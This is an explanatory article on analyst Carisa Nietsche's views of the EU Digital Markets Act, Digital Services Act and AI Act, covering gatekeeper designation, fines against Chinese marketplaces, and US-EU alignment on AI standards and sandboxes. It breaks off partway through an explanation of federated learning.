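# Carisa Nietsche on EU digital regulation: the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

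## Carisa Nietsche's work and the three EU laws

Carisa Nietsche is an American analyst of US-European relations. She wrote about European technology law at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, mainly from 2020 to 2023, when the European Union was drafting and passing new rules for online platforms and artificial intelligence. Her position is roughly that Europe is entitled to hold American technology firms to account, that Europe and the United States both lose when their rules diverge, and that China is the rival that should concern them both.

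The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets conduct rules in advance for the largest digital platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how online services handle illegal content, risks to users and transparency. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. Nietsche wrote about these laws while they were still drafts or, at the latest, a few weeks after two of them were adopted. All three are now law, and the AI Act in particular has changed a lot since she described it.

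### Career

Nietsche's training is in foreign policy. According to CNAS's *Carisa Nietsche*, a biography from her time on the staff, she took a master's degree in German and European studies at Georgetown University, interned at the US State Department's office for EU affairs and at the European Parliament, and specialised in Europe's relations with China, transatlantic technology policy and threats to democracy in Europe. Technology regulation was one of several subjects she covered, and the same page lists a co-written report on Russian paramilitaries and her own article on an alliance of semiconductor-producing countries. This background probably explains why she mostly asks how the EU laws would affect the transatlantic alliance and China, and only rarely how a given clause would work.

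From 2023 to 2026 she was an Arctic policy adviser at the US Defense Department, working on Arctic defence, cooperation with allies there and Greenland policy. She then joined Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, as a senior analyst for telecommunications, technology infrastructure and emerging markets. She also holds an adjunct post at CNAS.

Nietsche's work is a limited guide to the laws today because she left for the Defense Department before any company had to obey the DMA's conduct rules and before the AI Act became law. She appears to have made no public statement about the adopted laws since 2023. The politics have also changed. Nietsche was writing for two governments that had just agreed to coordinate, whereas Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, describes a "generational trust deficit" between Brussels and Washington that reaches well beyond technology.

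### The texts

Nietsche's views on the three laws have to be inferred from a few writings, only one of which is certainly hers alone.

*Opportunities for Transatlantic Cooperation on Technology Standards* (Nietsche, 2021) is a short policy brief on technical standards, the agreed specifications that firms can follow to show that a product meets a requirement. It starts from the claim that "the contest between autocracies and democracies will define the 21st century", then covers telecommunications, AI, internet-connected devices and the international bodies that set standards. The telecommunications section best shows how Nietsche thinks this contest works in practice. Companies vote on standards in industry bodies such as 3GPP, which sets most of the standards for 5G mobile networks. She writes that Beijing often directs Chinese companies to vote as a bloc, even for specifications that are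 not technically the best. She wanted Washington and Brussels to encourage their own companies to vote together for the best standard, whatever country it came from.

On connected devices, she said the United States should learn from Europe. The US had cybersecurity rules for devices the federal government buys but none for those consumers buy, while a European standards institute had published a consumer standard in 2020. On AI, she recommended that the United States regulate by risk, as the EU proposed to, and that the two sides run joint regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product under regulators' supervision before or while the full rules apply. She wrote the brief alone, but for several recommendations, including joint sandboxes, she cites a 2020 CNAS report by Julianne Smith and colleagues.

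The brief also places standards on the agenda of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which the United States and the EU set up in 2021 to coordinate trade and technology policy. Hamilton (2022) thanks Nietsche and several other contributors for background papers used in a policy brief for the Transatlantic Leadership Network on how the two governments could use the TTC for technical standards. This shows that her work circulated among specialists, but not that either government acted on it.

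On 28 December 2021, a month after the standards brief, TechCrunch published the opinion article *Europe's antitrust policy shouldn't ignore China*. It urges Europe to use the DMA, and its competition policy generally, against Chinese technology companies as well. CNAS reproduces the opening on its website without a byline, but Nietsche's Eurasia Group biography lists TechCrunch among the outlets that have carried her analysis, so she is probably the author.

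The article contains the plainest statement of the view that Europe's rules are legitimate: the DMA "is not wrong to keep U.S. tech companies accountable". But that sentence is a concession at the start of an argument about something else, and it gives no reasons why these firms need special rules or why these rules are the right ones. Her advice on connected devices is in some ways better evidence that she took European regulation seriously, because there she recommends that her own country copy some of it.

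The third text, *Lighting the Path*, is the longest and the hardest to credit to any one person. CNAS published this report on a joint technology strategy for the United States and Europe on 30 August 2022. The announcement, *New CNAS Report* (Nietsche, Jin and colleagues, 2022), lists seven authors. Nietsche is first, and her six CNAS colleagues follow in alphabetical order (Jin, Kelley, Kilcrease, Lamberth, Rasser and Seymour), which suggests that she led the work. The announcement doesn't specify who wrote which part, and the report's claims belong to all seven.

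They argue that the allies must manage the "rifts" between them and protect and promote their technological lead in seven areas, from semiconductors to standard-setting. The announcement gives four examples of rifts: digital sovereignty (the European aim of controlling its own digital rules and infrastructure and depending less on foreign suppliers), antitrust and competition policy, policy towards China, and privacy. The report treats regulation as an obstacle that the allies have to overcome before they can compete with authoritarian governments. An analysis office of the US Air Force, which had a similar interest, paid for part of the project, according to CNAS's *Developing a Transatlantic Technology Strategy*.

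CNAS also files podcasts under Nietsche's name. What guests say in them is the guests' opinion and is no evidence of hers.

The texts support some parts of her position better than others. China is a theme in all of them. The standards brief and the joint report both give good support to her point that divergence is harmful. In the brief, she complains that the American patchwork of state and industry rules hinders cooperation with Europe. Her position on the legitimacy of European regulation has the least support.

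### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA applies to gatekeepers, which are large, entrenched platform companies designated by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Ordinary competition law lets the Commission step in after a firm has abused its position, whereas the DMA sets rules for gatekeepers in advance. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of rivals, use the private data of businesses that sell through it to compete with them, or make them use its payment system. It must let people delete pre-installed apps and install app stores from other companies. A company normally qualifies as a gatekeeper if it passes a financial threshold and runs a "core platform service", such as a search engine, an app store or a social network, in at least three EU countries, with at least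 45 million monthly users and more than 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper that breaks the rules up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, and up to 20% for repeat offences.

The Commission proposed the law in December 2020. According to Clifford Chance's *Digital Markets Act* (2021), the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its amendments on 25 November 2021, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 15 December. The TechCrunch article came out thirteen days later and describes the bill as still making its way through the Parliament. This is slightly imprecise, since both institutions had by then settled their positions and had only to agree on a common text. There was still a little time to argue about who should count as a gatekeeper.

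The EU adopted the DMA in July 2022, a few weeks before *Lighting the Path* was published. The law entered into force on 1 November 2022 and has applied since 2 May 2023 (Hausfeld, *The EU Digital Markets Act*), but its conduct rules did not bind the first gatekeepers until 7 March 2024 (Graf, Mostyn and colleagues, *Handbook on Digital Markets Regulation*). By autumn 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund, there were seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. In April 2025, the Commission imposed the first penalties, fining Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling users about ways to pay outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for failing to offer a version of its service that needs less personal data.

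### The Digital Services Act

The DSA covers far more companies than the DMA and has a different purpose. It applies to online intermediaries of nearly every kind, from firms that transmit or store data to marketplaces and social networks. Its duties depend on a service's role and increase with its size, and very small firms are exempt from most of them. Platforms must give people a way to report illegal content, act quickly on reports, explain removals and hear appeals. They may not use profiling to target ads at minors. The strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks such as election manipulation and harm to children, and pay for independent audits. The Commission supervises them, and national authorities supervise the rest. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual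 turnover.

Clifford Chance's *New antitrust tools for the digital economy* (2022) dates the Commission's draft DSA and DMA to 15 December 2020, and the EU adopted both laws in July 2022. The DSA was therefore still a draft when Nietsche wrote her standards brief and had just been adopted when the joint report appeared. Of the three laws, it has the weakest link to her writings. The standards brief never mentions it, and the four rifts that CNAS named in announcing the joint report do not include rules on online content.

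On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese-founded shopping platform Temu €200 million under the DSA, as Geopolitechs' *Why Europe and China Are Heading Toward a Collision?* reports. In July the EU tied the DSA to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under this regulation, the Commission supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, starting from the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires of those services.

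### The AI Act

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could do. It bans some uses, such as systems that manipulate people or score them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. "High-risk" uses are lawful but carry heavy obligations. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples, and the category also includes AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter disclosure duties. The act also applies to companies outside Europe. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists providers, deployers, importers and distributors that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are.

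In November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Nietsche described it as a law about applications of AI. The act as adopted also regulates general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products, and her brief does not cover these rules. Providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

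The act takes effect in stages, and the July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of them. These are the main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with the original dates added where the amendment postponed them:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions |
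| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox running (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
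| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

As of December 2026, the AI Act is partly in operation. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities have been enforcing the prohibitions and transparency rules since August, and the AI Office can act against providers of general-purpose models. The high-risk duties, which are the core of the risk-based model that Nietsche recommended to Washington, do not yet apply. Once they do, they will generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly.

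In the amending regulation, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that should supervise compliance. The European Commission had asked two of Europe's own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by August 2025, and they missed the date. Such standards are voluntary, but without them companies have trouble knowing what the law requires of their products, and inspectors have trouble knowing what to check. In 2021, Nietsche had treated standards chiefly as an area where democracies might lose ground to China.

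## Using European platform rules against Chinese as well as American firms

The TechCrunch article, probably Nietsche's, carries the worry about China from the standards brief into competition law.

### The argument of December 2021

According to the TechCrunch article, China's technology giants are competing for size and for control of the global technology system, and the Chinese Communist Party helps them with subsidies and "sweetheart deals". Many Europeans are beginning to share Washington's view of this threat, but Europe still lacks the tools and the political will to deal with it. The article argues that the allies should align their responses to China, though they need not copy each other, and that each should rely on what it does best. Europe is best at making and enforcing competition policy, so it should use that policy to compete with China, "beginning with the DMA".

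The article argues that Europe should use the DMA "strategically". This could mean only that the Commission should apply the law to every Chinese company that meets the criteria, rather than spend all its effort on American ones. It could also mean that the EU should pick targets partly because they are Chinese. Calling the DMA a possible "tool to compete with China" seems closer to the second reading. But the article also accepts the DMA's use against American companies, which would be odd if the aim were to turn the law against one country. The first reading is easy to defend, but it adds little to what the law would do anyway. The second would be a real change of policy and is much more open to objection.

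Chinese regulators had been restraining the country's technology giants since late 2020 and penalised Tencent in 2021, as the Robert Schuman Foundation's *A comparative look at antitrust regulation of the digital economy* recounts. The picture of Beijing helping these companies to dominate was therefore too simple even in 2021. This doesn't refute the article, since a government can discipline a company at home and still help it abroad, but it suggests that Beijing cared about control as well as size.

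### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

Whether Europe could do what the article asked depends on how the DMA picks out gatekeepers. The adopted law has three requirements, with numbers attached to each:

- The company must have a significant impact on the EU market. Besides offering its service in at least three member states, it needs EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or a worldwide market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
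- The service must be an important gateway between businesses and their customers, which is what the 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users are meant to show.
- The company's position must be entrenched, which means that it reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A company that meets all the numerical thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then presumes that it is a gatekeeper. The company can argue that its case is exceptional. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* reports that the Commission immediately accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser, and accepted Apple's about iMessage and Microsoft's about Bing after a longer market investigation.

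The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the numerical thresholds if an investigation shows that it still meets the three requirements. It is now trying to do this with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which fall short of the thresholds but are the two largest cloud providers in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Despite that headline, the Commission had only told the two companies its preliminary view, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported a draft decision, but on 6 December Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, still described the designations as forthcoming.

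None of the numbers depends on where a company comes from. If the EU wanted to target Chinese companies, it would have to do so mainly through this more discretionary route.

### ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, notified the Commission in July 2023, and the Commission designated it two months later. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, but it qualified because the company as a whole was worth more than €75 billion.

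ByteDance argued in court that most of its value came from its business in China and that its low European turnover was a better guide to its position in Europe. The General Court disagreed. According to its press release of 17 July 2024, it held that the company's high global value, together with TikTok's large number of European users, reflected its financial capacity and its potential to make money from those users. According to Wolters Kluwer, the court also found that the Commission was wrong to dismiss the turnover argument as irrelevant, because a company may in principle use low turnover to show that its presence in Europe is limited. But ByteDance had produced no evidence that anything stopped it from using wealth generated in China to strengthen its position in the EU.

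This comes close to the concern in the article that Chinese companies would use scale built at home with state help to expand abroad. Europe's market-value threshold is a general rule that takes this scale into account without a China strategy, and the Commission doesn't have to prove anything about subsidies or the Communist Party.

The other part of ByteDance's defence is more awkward for the article's argument. Euronews' *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act* (2024) reports TikTok's claim that designating it risked "protecting actual gatekeepers from newer competitors like TikTok". Meta and Alphabet had imitated its short videos with Reels and Shorts, and many of its users also used rival networks. The court replied that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had since grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and that young users spent more time on it than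 on other networks. That answer is good on the facts, but the DMA exists partly to help challengers against established platforms, and here it restrains the Chinese company that was challenging Meta and Alphabet. The aim of opening markets to rivals can therefore conflict with the aim of competing with China.

ByteDance has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but the designation stands in the meantime. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026) points out in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that the opinion covers only some of ByteDance's arguments and is not a judgment.

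### Temu and AliExpress

Temu, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese group PDD, entered the EU in April 2023. By March 2024 it had about 75 million monthly users there, according to Reuters' *Temu will have to comply with tougher EU online content rules* (2024). Temu is not a gatekeeper under the DMA, although that figure is far above the law's threshold of 45 million monthly users.

Time is probably part of the explanation, since a company that arrived in April 2023 could not have three financial years of user numbers before the end of 2025, however fast it grew. The thresholds are therefore poorly suited to the kind of company the article describes, which uses backing from home to expand very quickly. Much of the harm to rivals may happen before such a company meets the test for an entrenched position.

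Alibaba is not on the DMA's list of gatekeepers either, and lack of time can't explain its absence, because its marketplace AliExpress has sold to Europeans for more than a decade. AliExpress had 193 million European users in 2025, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. When the EU institutions agreed on the DMA's text, the law firm Wilson Sonsini expected it to cover Alibaba. The threshold of 10,000 business users may be one reason that neither AliExpress nor Temu is covered. The law counts only businesses established in the EU, while both platforms grew by connecting European shoppers with sellers in China.

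If this guess is right, the DMA has a gap where the article proposes to use it. The law protects businesses that depend on a platform to reach their customers. A European toy shop that loses customers to Temu is competing with Temu's sellers, not depending on Temu, so rules about how a gatekeeper treats its business users would do little for it.

### The case against strategic use

Because the thresholds ignore nationality, the Commission can't designate a company for being Chinese. It can choose which gatekeepers to investigate first, and it could open a market investigation into Temu or AliExpress, as it did for cloud services. But it would then have to show that the platform is an important gateway with an entrenched position, and evidence about Beijing's ambitions would not help it do that.

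State support, which is central to the article's complaint, falls mostly under a different law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. The EU adopted it in 2022 to let the Commission act against subsidies from non-EU governments that distort competition in Europe. The idea predates the article, as Bruegel's *Competition policy* lists a November 2020 post about a plan for such powers. The article does, however, recommend using European competition policy "writ large" as well as the DMA, and control of foreign subsidies fits that advice better than the DMA does. CNAS's *Lighting the Path* (2022) also treats competition policy and subsidies separately. It recommends a transatlantic group on competition policy and, elsewhere, joint action against competitors' subsidies for semiconductors and clean energy.

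Using the DMA openly for strategic ends would also weaken Europe's claim to be neutral. ByteDance argued before the General Court that the Commission had breached the principle of equal treatment. It lost, but it would have had a better case if the Commission had announced a plan to use the DMA to compete with China. The problem would extend to American companies, since an EU that admits to choosing Chinese targets for strategic reasons can't easily deny choosing American ones in the same way. The best reply is that every regulator has to set priorities, and that the Commission treats nobody unfairly by looking hard at Chinese companies that already meet the criteria. This reply works for the mild reading of the article, but that reading makes the DMA a modest tool against China, because so far the law covers only one service from one Chinese company.

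### The charge that the DMA targets American companies

Some American critics share Nietsche's concern about China but draw the opposite conclusion about the DMA. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that the law puts American companies at a disadvantage and so helps Chinese ones, which may still sell the kind of integrated services that American platforms no longer can. Caro (2026), in *Europe's digital agenda is a gift to China*, objects to the DMA's "arbitrary thresholds" because they rely on market value and user counts instead of requiring regulators to prove dominance and harm.

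The list of gatekeepers gives these critics something to work with. This is how the services in the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* divide up:

| Gatekeeper | Home | Designated services |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | United States | 8 |
| Meta | United States | 5 |
| Apple | United States | 4 |
| Amazon | United States | 2 |
| Microsoft | United States | 2 |
| Booking | Netherlands, with an American parent company | 1 |
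| ByteDance | China | 1 |

American companies run at least 21 of the 23 services, and 22 if Booking counts as American. The same seven companies were still the only gatekeepers in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released third annual report* (2026). But ITIF is wrong to include ByteDance with Tencent and Alibaba among companies that face "no comparable regulatory burdens", because the Commission had designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper 17 months earlier.

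The EU answers that the same numerical thresholds apply to every company. The Commission made this argument against ByteDance when it insisted on assessing the company's entire value, wherever that value came from. The EU also deliberately dropped the need to prove dominance, the subject of Caro's complaint. CSIS's *Guarding the Gates* describes how Thierry Breton, the commissioner whom many regard as the DMA's architect, wanted Europe to set its rules "upfront" because antitrust litigation was slow and sometimes ineffective. Caro therefore describes the law fairly accurately but disagrees with the EU about whether it is a good way to regulate.

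Neutral criteria can still affect some firms much more than others, and the EU's legislators must have known roughly which companies theirs would cover. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the DMA draws heavily on earlier antitrust cases against Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. The firm also expected the act to cover some 15 to 20 other platforms, but only Booking and ByteDance have joined those five. The cloud cases will probably strengthen critics' suspicions, because the Commission is using its judgement to add two American services that don't meet the numerical thresholds.

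However, American companies lead most of these markets in Europe, so almost any rule based on size would mainly affect them. Better evidence of discrimination would be a European or Chinese company that clearly met every test and still escaped regulation. AliExpress comes closest, but it may have too few European sellers to qualify. The rules do affect American companies disproportionately, but it remains unproven that they deliberately discriminate. The accusation has still become a major dispute between Washington and Brussels.

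### Chinese marketplaces and the Digital Services Act

Europe has been much tougher on Chinese companies under the DSA. There is no good basis for attributing any view of that law to Nietsche, because the opening of the TechCrunch article discusses only the DMA, and the summary and recommendations of *Lighting the Path* mention neither the DMA nor the DSA. But the Commission's enforcement of the DSA bears on the article's claim that Europe lacked the tools and the will to confront Chinese technology companies.

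A platform can qualify for the DSA's strictest duties far more easily than it can become a gatekeeper under the DMA. It needs only 45 million monthly users, with no test of market value and no three-year wait. The Commission could therefore designate Temu in May 2024, 13 months after it arrived. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists AliExpress, TikTok, Temu and Shein among the designated platforms and finds that nearly half of the designated companies are not American.

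The first DSA fine, in December 2025, was €120 million for Elon Musk's X. The next two went to Chinese marketplaces, with Temu fined €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July. Chinese-founded companies account for €750 million of the first €870 million in fines, or about 86%.

The European Commission fined Temu for a poor risk assessment. Its *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. An independent testing organisation bought products on the platform for the Commission. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Temu had also failed to consider properly how its recommendations and its payments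 to influencers might spread illegal products. Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* reports that the company called the fine disproportionate and said it concerned its first assessment, from 2024, not its current systems.

In October the EU backed Temu's action plan, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). Three weeks later the European Commission issued a new preliminary finding against the company, describing its product checks as ineffective and its content moderation as weak (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). This finding concerns how Temu reduces the risks, whereas the fine concerned how it assessed them. The Commission also announced a preliminary finding against TikTok that month (European Commission, 2026).

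The article's second premise now looks dated, because Europe has tools that work on Chinese companies and is willing to use them. But the cases against the two marketplaces are about unsafe and illegal goods. The Commission didn't have to show that either company was dominant or had help from Beijing, and competition policy, which the article considered Europe's best instrument, played no part. The fines are also fair evidence against the complaint that Europe enforces the DSA only against American firms, but not against the same complaint about the DMA, whose first fines went to Apple and Meta.

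## Keeping US and EU rules for AI compatible

On AI, Nietsche asked more of Washington than of Brussels. Nietsche's 2021 standards brief proposes a single risk-based approach for the United States, along with joint regulatory sandboxes. It also proposes that the two sides explore federated learning, a way to train AI without gathering the data in one place, to ease their conflict over privacy. Because the technique is often expensive, the brief suggests they consider an accelerator fund for it.

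Some of these ideas were not new. For the sandboxes, Nietsche cites a report she co-wrote, published by CNAS (2020) and the German Marshall Fund, that describes them in nearly the same words. For federated learning and the proposed fund, she cites two papers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The joint report of August 2022 again recommended sandboxes. In its summary, CNAS also recommends a joint research initiative to inform standards, pairing standards work with innovation policy, and making the standards that support the AI Act compatible with those that support the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The summary replaces federated learning with "privacy-enhancing technologies" in general. It includes a recommendation that Congress pass a privacy law, but doesn't repeat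 the call for a unified American approach to AI. Because the report has seven authors, this is weak evidence that Nietsche had changed her mind.

### What the draft act would have banned

Nietsche wanted the US and the EU to align their AI rules partly to push back on Beijing. She acknowledged that the EU was reluctant to present its law as aimed at China, but wrote that the draft act "would de facto ban Beijing's high-risk applications of AI", meaning those that support a surveillance state and the repression of the Uighurs.

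This is wrong if read literally. The Commission's draft, like the adopted act, allowed "high-risk" uses under conditions and banned a separate list of uses. The banned uses included social scoring by public authorities and live facial recognition by police in public places, except in cases such as searches for missing children. Nietsche was probably using "high-risk" loosely to mean practices like these, which the draft largely banned.

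But the draft AI Act banned these systems only in Europe. It applied to companies that put AI on the EU market, to users in the EU, and to providers and users elsewhere if the system's output was used in the EU. Police in Xinjiang who use a camera network to watch local residents meet none of these conditions. The draft also didn't stop European companies from exporting such systems, and its list of banned systems didn't include software that sorts faces by ethnicity.

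The adopted act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, so Nietsche's claim fits the final law somewhat better than it fit the draft. Any effect on Beijing is still indirect. Chinese suppliers may lose European sales, and other democracies may copy the bans.

### How much compatibility

"Compatible" rules could mean any of these:

- **Shared principles:** both governments want AI to be safe and fair, and each writes its own rules.
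- **Compatible standards:** a company can use the same tests and documents to meet both sets of rules, even where the rules differ.
- **Mutual recognition:** each side accepts the other's approval, so a product cleared in one market needs no second check in the other.
- **Identical law:** both sides impose the same duties.

The joint report clearly calls for compatible standards. The brief is more ambitious but vaguer. Nietsche writes that the US and EU "must align their regulations", and she wants American law to share the AI Act's risk-based structure. She doesn't ask Congress to copy the Act, and she never proposes mutual recognition.

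Hamilton's *Promoting U.S.-EU Coordination and Cooperation on Technology Standards* describes a North Atlantic Standards Approval Council, a stronger mechanism than either of Nietsche's texts proposes. Its expert panels would decide which standards satisfy a given legal requirement, and companies could then use an approved standard in both markets. But regulators on both sides must first have "essentially equivalent regulations". The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk rules, so for most AI products the panels would have only European requirements to assess standards against.

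### A hiring tool sold in both markets

Suppose an American company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs to employers in New York and Munich.

The EU treats using AI to analyse CVs as high-risk (Euronews, 2025). Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the company will have to manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, document how it works and make human oversight possible. No US federal statute imposes comparable duties on hiring software. Federal civil-rights law forbids employers to discriminate, whatever tools they use, and New York City also requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools.

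Regulators in both places therefore want to know whether the tool treats some groups worse than others, and a common test method would let the company measure this once. Suppose a laboratory gives the tool 1,000 CVs from men and 1,000 comparable ones from women. The tool shortlists 300 of the men (30%) and 240 of the women (24%), so it selects women at 0.8 times the rate of men. The company could put the same figure, test data and laboratory report in its European and American files. A joint sandbox could save it more trouble by letting regulators from both sides comment on the test before the company paid for it.

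Neither arrangement would settle whether a ratio of 0.8 is high enough. New York City requires employers to publish these ratios but sets no minimum. In the EU, the company would have to judge whether the gap was likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and, if so, correct it. The New York audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, while EU equality law also covers age, disability, religion and sexual orientation.

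A bias test that is routine in New York may need a legal justification in Munich. To look for ethnic bias, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this year's amendments let more companies use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and after considering synthetic or less sensitive data.

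Without a matching US statute, good results in a European test would also have little legal effect in America. No American regulator would have to accept them, and a rejected applicant could still sue the employer. The common test would save the company money on testing and paperwork, but the company would still face two sets of legal risks.

### Joint sandboxes

Nietsche claims that joint sandboxes "would ensure" that AI regulation doesn't diverge across the Atlantic. This is too strong, because legislators decide the rules, and a sandbox mostly helps regulators and companies work out how to apply them. Her proposal to use sandboxes to develop joint regulatory frameworks made more sense in 2021, when neither side had passed its main AI rules. Today a joint sandbox could influence how European regulators interpret the AI Act, but only the EU's legislators can change the act.

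She recommended learning from Norway, but Norway is an easier case. Its data protection authority runs the sandbox and applies the GDPR, which Norway follows although it is outside the EU. A US-EU sandbox would have no single regulator or law. Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* describes American oversight of AI as "highly distributed across federal agencies", many of which have no new legal powers to oversee it. For the hiring tool, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law could explain how it would view the test results, but it has no power to approve the tool.

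The EU is still building its own sandboxes under the amended act. In a sandbox, a company and a regulator agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time, sometimes in real-world conditions. Member states must set up sandboxes but may do so jointly. The Commission's AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This could be useful to the big American developers, although smaller companies get priority. But the provisions on joint sandboxes give no role to regulators from outside the EU, and there appears to be no joint US-EU sandbox of the kind Nietsche proposed.

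In *Europe's AI Sandboxes*, Girod describes a two-year European project to standardise sandboxes and a €220 million investment in four of them, for food, healthcare, manufacturing and smart cities. It is uncertain whether the results will justify this effort. Financial regulators have used sandboxes for about a decade, and the evidence suggests that participating companies benefit, but there is little evidence on whether regulators learn much or the public gains. Taking part in an AI sandbox also doesn't earn a company a legal presumption that its product complies with the AI Act, so some companies may prefer to follow a standard.

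### Standards beneath the two frameworks

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a finished European standard gains this legal weight once the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the AI Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The first standard to get this far is EN 18286, on the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must have. It covers matters such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable on 14 October 2026, when it was listed in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It is part of a larger set that will also cover risk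 management, cybersecurity and logging.

NIST's framework, available since January 2023, advises organisations on how to govern AI and how to identify, measure and manage its risks. An American company that already follows it should have a head start in Europe, since much of the work is the same. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, and its framework has no pass-or-fail test. Under the AI Act, the company has to meet legal requirements regardless of how much risk it is willing to accept. It can therefore use its NIST paperwork to support a European compliance file, but that paperwork isn't enough on its own.

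The joint report recommended compatibility at a good time, because both the framework and the act were still drafts in August 2022. Four months later, the US and the EU agreed on a roadmap for AI through the Trade and Technology Council. *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps* (2022) explains that they wanted a shared understanding of terms such as "risk", "bias" and "robustness", rather than harmonised regulation. They planned to compare how key documents on each side, including NIST's framework, used these terms. They still disagreed about who should assess risks and how much should be voluntary. In 2023 they published a first list of agreed terms, which was useful groundwork but not enough for a company to test a hiring tool.

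Another obstacle is who writes the standards. Hamilton reported that the committees of CEN and CENELEC generally excluded people from outside the EU from drafting, and that the few who took part could not vote. Nietsche advises American and European companies to vote together for the best standard, but they can do this only in bodies where both have a vote. Orrick reports that the 2026 amendments require the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and the EU's product-safety laws. This should save companies some duplication within Europe, but it does not link the European standards to NIST's framework.

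The recommendation to pair standards with innovation probably rests on Nietsche's argument about telecommunications in the brief. Companies that develop a technology first are in a better position to draft its standards, so governments that want influence over standards should also fund research. Washington and the Commission agreed in January 2023 to do joint AI research, but on uses such as weather forecasting, health and electricity grids. The hiring example suggests that research on how to test AI systems would be more useful for standards.

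### Federated learning and privacy

Training an AI system usually means collecting data in one place, which is difficult if the data concerns Europeans and the place is in the United States. Federated learning works differently:

1. A central server sends the same model to every participant, such as a group of employers.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.
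3. The participants send the changed parameters back to the server but keep the data.
4. The server averages the parameters, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and sends out the new model.
5. They repeat the process until the model stops improving.

If a German employer trains a model on 3,000 applications, which never leave Germany, and an American employer trains it on 1,000, the German result gets three-quarters of the weight. A parameter that is 0.40 in the German result and 0.60 in the American one becomes 0.45.

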